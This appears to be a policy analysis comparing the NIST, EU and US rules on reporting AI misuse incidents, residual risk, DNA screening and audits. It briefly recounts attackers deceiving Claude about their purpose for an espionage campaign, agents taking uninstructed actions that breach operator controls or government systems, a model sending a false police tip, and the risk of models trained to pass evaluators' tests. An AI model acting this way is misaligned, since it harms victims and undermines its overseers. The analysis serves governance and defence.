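NIST uses "model flaw" to mean a weakness that could lead to misuse, such as a gap in a safeguard, whether or not anyone has exploited it. It suggests that developers publish a vulnerability disclosure policy explaining how researchers should share a flaw with the company and the public, and how the company will respond. The developer's safe harbour for good-faith research covers only people who follow this policy.

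A safe harbour binds only the developer that offers it, so it can't protect a researcher from a prosecutor or from another company whose systems the research affected. Its value also depends on the disclosure policy, which the developer writes. That policy could ban publication indefinitely or give the developer unlimited time to reply to researchers, and NIST suggests no time limit for either.

Developers can also pay for reports through a bounty programme. NIST recommends that they learn from software companies' programmes, publish the terms and explain how to report a flaw. Software bounties often reward a working demonstration, but a full demonstration of weapons misuse could include the dangerous answer itself. Developers would therefore do better to pay for proof that a safeguard failed and to ask researchers not to keep or circulate the model's output.

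### What the NIST guidelines leave open

Once a developer knows of misuse, NIST recommends that it define which events it will report, collect verified cases in a common format, and share them with relevant third parties such as incident databases and other developers. NIST also recommends that the developer describe this process in writing, with an example of an incident and who would be told about it.

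The choice of events makes a large difference. Suppose someone wants a model's help with a chemical weapon. The case could pass through four stages:

1. The model refuses the request.
2. The person gets past the refusal and receives a useful answer.
3. Police find the person with materials for the weapon.
4. The person carries out an attack.

One company could report every case from the first stage and another only completed attacks, and both would be following the guidelines. If the first published 500 incidents a year and the second none, readers would learn almost nothing about which model was more dangerous.

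The guidelines also don't require developers to report incidents to any particular authority. NIST mentions law enforcement officials among the groups that can help track misuse, but its examples of where to send verified reports are databases and other developers.

The proposed measures also set no deadline for reporting. Developers should settle concerns "in a timely fashion", but this applies to complaints and warnings the company receives, not to reports it sends. Waiting until a case is "verified" could delay a report by weeks, particularly in weapons cases, where a company may need information from an intelligence agency to learn whether a threat was real.

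ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which the think tank's Center for Data Innovation submitted on the first draft, recommended an incident reporting mechanism to track misuse after deployment. The second draft only partly meets this request, because it calls for each developer to report but creates no central place to receive the reports.

A presentation from Carnegie Mellon University (2026) at NIST's May workshop included a stronger option, a mandatory repository under federal oversight. Its main advantage would be that reports are first-hand and validated. Public incident databases often depend on press coverage, which is a poor source for misuse known only to the developer and the attacker. But a mandatory repository would need a legal basis, which a NIST guideline can't supply.

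Existing federal schemes for sharing such information are voluntary. CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, has published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on how AI companies can share incident information with the government and each other. The playbook is about cybersecurity, so it would be of little help to a developer that uncovered a plan for a biological attack.

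NIST may fill some of the gaps. It lists incident information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among its areas for future work. MeriTalk reports that it also plans a standing group of outside experts and companies that would exchange lessons and could hold rehearsals. The US work began with a concern about systems that break down. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the White House plan behind it, which aims to limit the effect on critical services "if systems fail". This may help explain why guidance on deliberate misuse has come more slowly.

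### What counts as a serious incident in the EU?

The EU Code of Practice takes its definition of a serious incident from Article 3 of the AI Act. The term covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
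- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" allows the definition to cover misuse. A model that helps someone make a weapon has not malfunctioned in the usual sense, but its help may still have led to deaths. A plot that harms nobody is not covered, even if the model gave substantial help.

The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm:

| Result of the model's involvement | Initial report |
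|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | Within 5 days |
| A death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Within 15 days |

These are upper limits, because providers must also report "without undue delay". The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances. An event can belong in more than one row. For example, a cyberattack that permanently disabled a power station and killed a worker would require a report within two days. If engineers restored the power by the next morning, the disruption might not count as irreversible, in which case the five-day limit would apply.

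The Code sets a separate deadline for reporting cyberattacks, but the Act's definition does not name them. A provider could argue that an attack in which spies only copied files caused none of the four results it lists. The Code's list suggests that its drafters meant serious attacks of this kind to count, and a cautious provider would report them.

It makes sense to report cyberattacks quickly, because an intruder may still be inside the network or about to attack someone else. An infectious disease can also keep spreading, so the ten-day deadline for reporting a death seems too long. If the number of infections doubled every three days, it would grow about tenfold in ten days, compared with about 1.6-fold in two. Hospitals would probably raise the alarm first, but the provider might have the only record of what the attacker asked the model for, which could help doctors and investigators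 identify the pathogen.

### When the clock starts, and what the report contains

The deadline runs from the day the provider learns of its model's involvement, or has good reason to suspect it. This can be long after the event. Suppose an attack kills someone on 1 March, and on 22 April the police tell the provider that the attacker used its model. The provider then has until 2 May to report, 62 days after the attack.

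A provider could therefore delay its deadlines by not looking for misuse, so the Code requires providers to review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users and for companies that build on the model to report incidents to the provider or directly to the authorities.

The initial report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. It contains seven kinds of information, as far as the provider knows them:

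- when the incident began and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- which model was involved
- the available material showing the model's involvement
- what the provider has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

While the incident is unresolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks. It sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. By then it must have added a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any failure of the safeguards. It must also report related patterns from its monitoring. The provider may cover several similar incidents in one report if they happen within the reporting period. It keeps its records for at least five years.

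Requiring only basic facts at first is sensible because two days is enough time to warn an authority that a model may have helped disable a power grid, but rarely enough to establish why the safeguards failed.

### The US practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government communications, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on their own. The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures.

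An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor any "adversarial source" directed it, so ordinary misuse is not a control incident. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a bank, the break-in does not count, however much damage it causes. Hijacking a company's agent by hiding instructions in a text it reads does not count either, because NIST, NSA and CISA treat the resulting actions as instructed.

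The last three practices cover reporting. The company first coordinates with affected parties, including organisations whose systems an agent used on the way to its final target. According to a summary in the National Law Review, it should give their security teams timelines and transcripts. It then notifies government as the law requires and also voluntarily tells NIST's AI centre and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. The voluntary reports should explain why the agent acted as it did, as well as which systems it compromised.

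The final practice is to inform the public "as early as feasible" where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This wording does not specify a number of days.

Recent cases suggest that such notices can take months. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, describes several from 2026. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A deadline like the EU's would not have helped during that time, because it would not have begun until someone noticed the tip. Mitiga sells security services, so the writer has a commercial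 reason to stress the danger to victims.

The new definition could be used beyond the companies it was written for. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect it to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A contract that copied it unchanged would not require a supplier to tell its customers that someone had deliberately used its model to attack them.

### One case under each document: GTG-1002

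In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its Claude model for a large espionage campaign. The company believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers gave the model a false account of their purpose and used it for most of the work of trying to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases.

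Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated it over the next ten days. During that time it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its account on 13 November, about two months after detecting the campaign.

| Document | Would the campaign count? | Who would receive a report? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST misuse guidelines | Yes, if the developer's own definition included it | Third parties the developer considers relevant | No deadline |
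| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office and any applicable national authorities | About 20 to 30 September 2025 |
| US practices of October 2026 | No, because people directed the agents | Nobody under these practices | Not applicable |

The September dates depend on when the reporting period began. Anthropic could see at once that its model was involved, but it may have needed the investigation to learn that some break-ins had succeeded. Counting five days from detection gives 20 September, and counting from the end of the investigation gives 30 September. If the company had resolved the incident by 25 September, its final report would have had to reach the AI Office by 24 November.

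Anthropic had signed the Code that summer, although the AI Office could not yet enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The company did not say in its public account whether it had notified the AI Office. The Code requires providers to notify the authorities whether or not they inform the public, so publication in November would not have replaced a report in September.

The same publication fits the NIST misuse guidelines well. Anthropic verified the case, described it and shared it publicly, including with other developers. But a company could also have claimed to follow the guidelines if it had waited another year or told only one incident database. Some security researchers criticised Anthropic's account for leaving out technical traces that other organisations could have looked for in their own systems. The guidelines recommend a common format but do not specify whether reports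 should include such traces.

A planned US rule would set reporting deadlines for some victims of a campaign like this one. Critical infrastructure organisations would generally have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA, from when they reasonably believe it happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The rule was still awaiting White House approval on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Because victims would file these reports, CISA might learn of a break-in but not of a model's role in it, which the developer knew about first in the GTG-1002 case.

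### Near misses

The EU Code of Practice defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Providers don't have to report near misses separately, and mention them only as part of the patterns they describe when reporting an incident that did happen. If a provider discovered that its model had helped someone plan a biological attack, and the police had arrested that person before the attack, the incident rules would not require the provider to tell the AI Office.

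This is a serious gap for weapons because completed attacks are so rare that near misses will probably provide most of the evidence on how people try to misuse models and which safeguards stop them. Developers may be reluctant to report their own near misses, so a purely voluntary system is likely to leave out some of the most useful cases.

Developers that quickly share incident reports with each other could also stop an attacker who moves from one service to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five developers has a 30% chance of noticing a person's plan. If the person tries all five services and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one developer notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. That developer can close the person's account only on its own service, but if it warns the other developers, they can block the person too.

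Sharing names on weak evidence would harm innocent people. In the earlier example of classifier alarms, human reviewers judged about 29 requests to be malicious, but about 20 of them were harmless. If a developer shared the names behind all of these requests, more than two-thirds would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. Descriptions of methods carry less of this risk, so developers can often share them sooner than names.

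A duty to report every failed attempt would also make the important cases harder to find. If a model received ten malicious requests a day, its developer would have to file 3,650 reports a year, most of them about people who gave up when the model refused. A standard could instead require a report when someone gets past a safeguard and receives substantial help with a weapon, or takes a practical step towards an attack. NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to score the severity of control incidents and near misses, but list severity scores as an area for future work. A similar scale for misuse would help developers decide which cases to report immediately.

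### Reports that could help the next attacker

A useful incident report includes the attacker's request, the model's output and the reason the safeguards failed. In a weapons case, these details would also be the most useful to someone else trying to repeat the attempt.

The EU Code of Practice requires all three in the root cause analysis. The more severe the incident, the more detail the report must give. Providers may redact information as far as other EU law requires, but the reporting measures contain no separate exception for dangerous technical knowledge. The reports go to authorities, not the public, which reduces the danger if the authorities store them securely and limit who can read them.

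NIST leaves more to the developer's judgment. The developer should weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing an incident, much as with sensitive threat profiles. The guidelines give no procedure for weighing them, so two companies with similar cases could reach opposite decisions, and a cautious one might report nothing.

In cybersecurity, the established practice is that a researcher tells the software maker about a flaw, and the details become public after the maker has repaired it. This can work for a gap in a model's safeguards, as long as other developers have time to check whether their models share it. It does not work for instructions on making a weapon, because no software update can make them harmless.

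A standard could therefore set different levels of detail for three audiences when a weapons-related incident is reported. The public would get the date, the broad type of harm, whether safeguards failed and what the developer did. Other developers would also learn how the safeguards failed, with a harmless request in place of the original. Only a government body with qualified staff and secure systems would receive the model's answer and the full record of the conversation. A common format with separate fields would let a developer remove one part without rewriting the rest.

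If the public part of an incident report confirmed that a named model gave real help with a weapon, other attackers would learn which model to try. The developer might therefore leave out the name until it had fixed the safeguard. That reason would no longer apply after the fix, and a time limit on withholding the name would keep a company from using security as an excuse to avoid embarrassment.

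## How is it decided that the measures are enough, and who checks?

After assessing the risk, testing the model and adding safeguards, a developer has to decide whether to release it. Under the fifth objective of the NIST misuse guidelines, this decision depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

### From safeguards to a release decision

NIST asks the developer to consider how each planned release would affect the risk of misuse, for example through the number of people who can use the model and how much access they get. A chatbot and a downloadable version of the same model therefore need separate estimates. The developer bases each estimate on its own tests and on comparisons with similar models already in use. If it adds a safeguard because of the results, it should consider repeating the red-team tests.

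If the residual risk is too high, the developer can add more safeguards, take time to get a better estimate, limit the release or delay it. The most drastic option, "Stop developing a model", appears only as a row heading in an appendix table, and the text in that row suggests only "significant changes" to the development plan, including a delay if necessary. A developer could therefore follow the guidelines without deciding what would make it abandon a model.

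The margin of safety is a buffer between the risk the developer has measured and the risk the release may really carry. It allows for what attackers learn after the release. NIST wants it to be larger for severe or uncertain risks, but doesn't suggest a size.

### How reliable is the 80%?

In the earlier invented example, a model released without safeguards had a marginal risk of 0.25 successful attacks over ten years. Safeguards that remove 80% of this risk leave a risk of 0.25 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.05. The result changes considerably if the 80% is wrong.

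| Share of the risk removed | Residual risk over ten years | One extra attack every |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0125 | 800 years |
| 90% | 0.025 | 400 years |
| 80% | 0.05 | 200 years |
| 60% | 0.10 | 100 years |

Suppose the developer accepts a residual risk of at most 0.06, and its 80% comes from an exercise in which safeguards stopped 40 of 50 simulated attackers. With so few attackers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, which means a residual risk of about 0.03 to 0.08. The best estimate is within the limit, but the cautious one is not. The developer has four options:

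- **Release** the model on the best estimate, with almost no margin of safety.
- **Limit** the release to vetted users. If this halves the risk, the cautious estimate falls to about 0.04.
- **Delay** the release and run a larger exercise. If safeguards stop 400 of 500 simulated attackers, the range narrows to between 76% and 83%, and the cautious estimate is just under 0.06.
- **Stop** if the larger exercise goes badly. Safeguards that remove only half the risk would leave 0.125, about twice the limit.

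A larger exercise reduces only the error due to chance. It doesn't help if real attackers are more skilled than the red team or if someone later finds a better way past the safeguards.

The share of attackers stopped may also differ from the share of risk removed. If 80% of would-be attackers are amateurs who account for only half the risk, a safeguard that stops every amateur but no trained scientist leaves the other half, a residual risk of 0.125.

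The marginal risk is also uncertain. In the earlier example, plausible inputs gave values from 0.02 to 0.70. If safeguards remove between 60% and 90% of that risk, the residual risk could be from 0.002 to 0.28, a 140-fold range. A release is therefore much easier to defend when tests show that the model gives attackers little help even without safeguards. At a marginal risk of 0.02, the developer would stay within its limit even if every safeguard failed.

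### The decision under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a safety margin, while NIST only asks developers to consider one. Under the Code, a provider may develop, release or use a model only if it finds both the overall systemic risk and each separate risk acceptable, using the risk tiers or other criteria it has set. A provider therefore can't continue training a model whose risk it has judged unacceptable.

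If the risk is unacceptable, or can be expected to become so soon, the provider must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment. The Code also addresses the uncertainty in the 80% figure. The more a provider's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test it, including against deliberate attempts to defeat it. The provider must also consider how likely the safeguard's effectiveness is to change.

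The provider explains its decision in a report to the AI Office. It must justify why the risk is acceptable, describe who influenced the decision, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, the justification might no longer hold if someone published a reliable way to bypass the model's classifiers, and the provider would then have to update the report. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

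The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The Code does not require the provider to wait for approval, so the provider still decides whether to release the model, as it does under the NIST guidelines. However, the AI Office can read the provider's reasons and question them.

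### Screening DNA orders

The residual risk also depends on protections that the developer doesn't control. Someone planning a biological attack may need to order DNA, and suppliers can check both the order and the customer before making the DNA. ISO 20688-2, a voluntary international consensus standard from 2024 for producers of synthetic genes, covers biosecurity as well as quality control.

NIST suggests that AI developers help suppliers prepare for customers who use a model to get around these checks. One idea is to attach a digitally signed certificate to a DNA design, recording the design's origin and intended use. Suppliers could then look more closely at orders without a certificate, but they could hardly refuse them all, because many scientists design DNA without these models.

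Screening reduces successful attacks both with and without the model, so its effect on marginal risk isn't obvious. In the invented example, the expected number of successful attacks was 0.20 without the model and 0.45 with it. If new screening stops half the attacks that would otherwise succeed in both cases, these numbers fall to 0.10 and 0.225, and the marginal risk, which is the difference between them, falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

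But the model might also help attackers evade screening. If screening stops half the attacks without the model but only a fifth of those with it, the numbers become 0.10 without the model and 0.36 with it. The marginal risk then rises slightly, to 0.26, even though there are fewer attacks in total. Developers therefore need to test whether their models help people evade screening.

Developers must also avoid counting the same protection twice. If an estimate of an attacker's chance of success already accounts for DNA screening, the developer can't subtract the effect of screening again when calculating the residual risk. Screening also does nothing to prevent chemical, radiological or explosive attacks. Preventing those depends on controls over other materials.

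### Repairing software flaws

In cybersecurity, the equivalent protection is to repair flaws before attackers use them. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how software makers receive reports of flaws and tell users about them, and its companion, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how they investigate and fix the flaws. Like NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, these standards could reduce the harm an attacker does with a model's help, but they don't limit what the model will do for the attacker.

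In NIST's earlier example, a model that automates a fifth of an attacker's work lets the attacker carry out 25% more attacks. To keep total harm the same, defenders would have to cut the attacks' success rate by a fifth, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If safeguards prevent 80% of the extra attacks, the number of attacks rises by only 5%, and defenders need to cut the success rate by slightly less than 5%.

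Defenders may still fall behind. If a software maker receives 100 valid reports of flaws a month and can repair only 60, its backlog grows by 480 a year. A standard on handling reports can help the company decide which flaws to fix first, but it doesn't provide more engineers to fix them. NIST also warns that automated attacks could overwhelm defenders' resources.

An AI developer can't make a DNA supplier screen its orders or a hospital install a patch. If the developer relies on such protections to justify releasing a model, it should say so and reconsider the release if they weaken. Under the EU Code of Practice, these protections would be among the conditions that a provider has to list in its report.

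### Who checks?

The developer checks first, and it usually has a financial interest in releasing the model. Under the Code, providers can divide responsibility for managing risk. A board committee or independent body oversees risk management, and an executive who doesn't run research or product development monitors it. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, tells the board or another independent body whether the process is adequate. Smaller companies can use a simpler arrangement. The NIST guidelines recommend that developers plan how they will make release decisions but don't specify who should make them.

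Several companies have created similar roles in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), a University of Oxford research memo, compared five of these frameworks with international risk management standards. At the time, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive at Anthropic decided whether certain measures were sufficient, and OpenAI had a board committee with an oversight role. Most of the frameworks did not clearly promise enough resources for the people responsible.

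Outside evaluators test the model itself. Under the EU Code of Practice, they must know the field, have experience of testing models, and protect confidential information. The provider can't store or analyse their test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass their tests. The provider must also explain its choice of evaluator and give the AI Office any available reports, as far as confidentiality allows.

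The provider still appoints the evaluator, which may hesitate to criticise a company that could hire it again. The provider has to explain its choice, so the AI Office has a chance to notice if a strict evaluator is replaced with a lenient one.

Government evaluators don't depend on developers for business. NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI, made testing agreements with AI developers in May 2026. The centre can use government information about threats. A voluntary agreement gives it access to models, but not necessarily the power to block a release.

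An auditor checks whether a company has done what it said it would do or what a rule requires. Illinois law will require the companies it covers to have outside audits from 2028. Auditors will need clear criteria by then, and the planned US consensus standard from INCITS might eventually supply some.

### What could an auditor verify?

The NIST guidelines and the EU Code of Practice mostly prescribe processes, and an auditor can check many of these from a company's records. Using the documents that NIST suggests, an auditor could separate facts from judgements as follows:

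| Evidence | What an auditor could confirm | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| List of safeguards | The released model has all of them | Whether they are sufficient |
| Red-team records | The team's skills, time, access and results | Whether real attackers would do better |
| Risk estimate | The calculations and where the inputs came from | Whether the inputs are realistic |
| Limit on acceptable risk | The company set it before it saw the test results | Whether the limit is low enough |
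| Reasons for release | The company followed its own decision process | Whether it should have released the model |

A company that calculated a residual risk of 0.08 could raise its limit from 0.06 to 0.10 and then report that the model had passed. The Code makes this easier to detect, because providers must number and date each version of their safety framework and explain what they changed. At least once a year after a model goes on the market, they must also assess whether the framework is still adequate and record any failures to follow it. An auditor could compare these records with the date of each release.

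Under the NIST guidelines, a developer can replace any practice with another, so the auditor may first have to decide whether the alternative is as good. NIST expects auditors and outside evaluators to help define the standards for this work, which suggests that there was no settled method for auditing misuse risk in January 2025.

### What did experts expect in 2024?

Many experts favoured outside checks before the EU Code of Practice existed. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, November 2024) surveyed 76 experts on whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: CBRN, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and harmful bias. The percentages below are the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks.

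| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing procedure | 63–83% |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Limits on intolerable risk set by a third party | 51–78% |

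At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. The Code, published eight months later, includes versions of several of them, such as incident reports, risk assessments and outside evaluations. Uuk and colleagues took their list from measures that others had already proposed, so this overlap doesn't show that the survey influenced the Code.

The survey recorded opinions, so it can't show how well any measure works. It also assumed that the law would require the measures, companies would carry them out well, and competent regulators would oversee them. But voluntary guidelines such as NIST's are neither required by law nor overseen by regulators. Only six of the experts (7.9%) worked in industry, so the survey also provides little evidence of how developers saw the practical difficulties.

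### Are standards too slow?

Formal standards take years to write and are slow to change. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO reviews its standards every five years, while the IEC's review period ranges from three to twelve years. European standards take six years to develop on average, so one begun in 2026 would appear in 2032 and, with a five-year review cycle, would first be reviewed in 2037. Any benchmark it named would probably be out of date long before then.

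Less formal documents aren't always finished sooner. NIST's misuse guidelines, for example, still appear to be a draft. Companies can update their own frameworks more easily, but they can also weaken them quickly.

The criticism applies more to tests and thresholds than to basic duties. A requirement to set the limit before seeing the results, or to record who approved a release, could last for many years. Standards committees could put such duties in the main standard and list suitable tests in a separate document that experts revise each year. The "state of the art" wording in the EU Code of Practice serves a similar purpose.

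### Can a company follow the rules without reducing the risk?

Suppose one company accepts a residual risk of 0.01 and another accepts 0.20. Only the second can release a model with a residual risk of 0.05. Both could produce complete records and pass an audit, even if the second company had done nothing to make its model safer. NIST says that following its practices can't guarantee that nobody will misuse a model.

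Regulating outcomes instead would be difficult because weapons attacks are too rare to provide enough evidence. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of aviation, which limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Airlines fly often enough to provide a great deal of evidence about what goes wrong. In the invented example, the expected number of attacks over ten years is 0.45 without safeguards and 0.25 with them, including attacks that would happen without the model. The chance of no attack in those ten years is then about 64% without safeguards and 78% with them, so a decade without an attack would give a regulator very little evidence about whether the safeguards had worked.

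Good processes can still reduce risk indirectly. A red-team exercise may reveal a weakness that the developer then repairs, and executives may hesitate to approve a release if they have to sign a written justification. But these benefits depend on the developer acting on what it learns.

A standard could instead require results that evaluators can measure before release. For example, it could require safeguards to stop a minimum share of attempts by a red team with specified skills, time and access. This would give auditors firmer evidence to check than a list of documents, though passing would not prove that the model was safe. The minimum would also need regular review.

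### Do companies and standards bodies mean the same thing?

Company frameworks and formal standards often use different terms for similar steps, and sometimes the same term for different ones. Ziosi and colleagues describe several examples:

| Formal standards | Company safety frameworks |
|---|---|
| "Risk criteria" are the terms for judging how significant a risk is | "Capability thresholds" usually do this job |
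| "Risk evaluation" compares the estimated risk with the criteria | "Model evaluation" tests what a model can do |
| "Risk treatment" changes the risk | "Mitigations" or "safeguards" do this job |

An auditor who asks for a company's "risk evaluation" could therefore receive test scores instead of an explanation of why the risk is acceptable. Formal standards also sometimes define the same term differently. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the medical device standard defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

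Formal standards link their criteria to likelihood and consequences, but company thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, so it is unclear whether a company's top tier for biological weapons represents the same level of risk as its top tier for cyberattacks. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards make this link explicit.

The memo also calls for clear procedures for residual risk, the risk that remains after measures are in place. Formal standards require an organisation to decide whether this risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, to take further measures. Among the 2025 frameworks, Meta's included an assessment of residual risk, and one of Microsoft's criteria for releasing a model was whether its marginal benefits outweighed that risk. Under the memo's proposal, companies that weigh benefits against residual risk would explain how they do so.

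Company frameworks also contain useful ideas that the general standards lack, such as channels for reporting serious incidents and simple early tests that trigger more thorough ones. Several of the memo's authors work for organisations involved in standards, so they may be more optimistic than developers about combining the two approaches.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on including safety in standards, offers one possible way to combine safety measures. It puts safe design first, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for users. For a general-purpose model, this order would favour keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model over adding classifiers later. The last step would need rethinking, because safety warnings don't deter someone who intends to cause harm.
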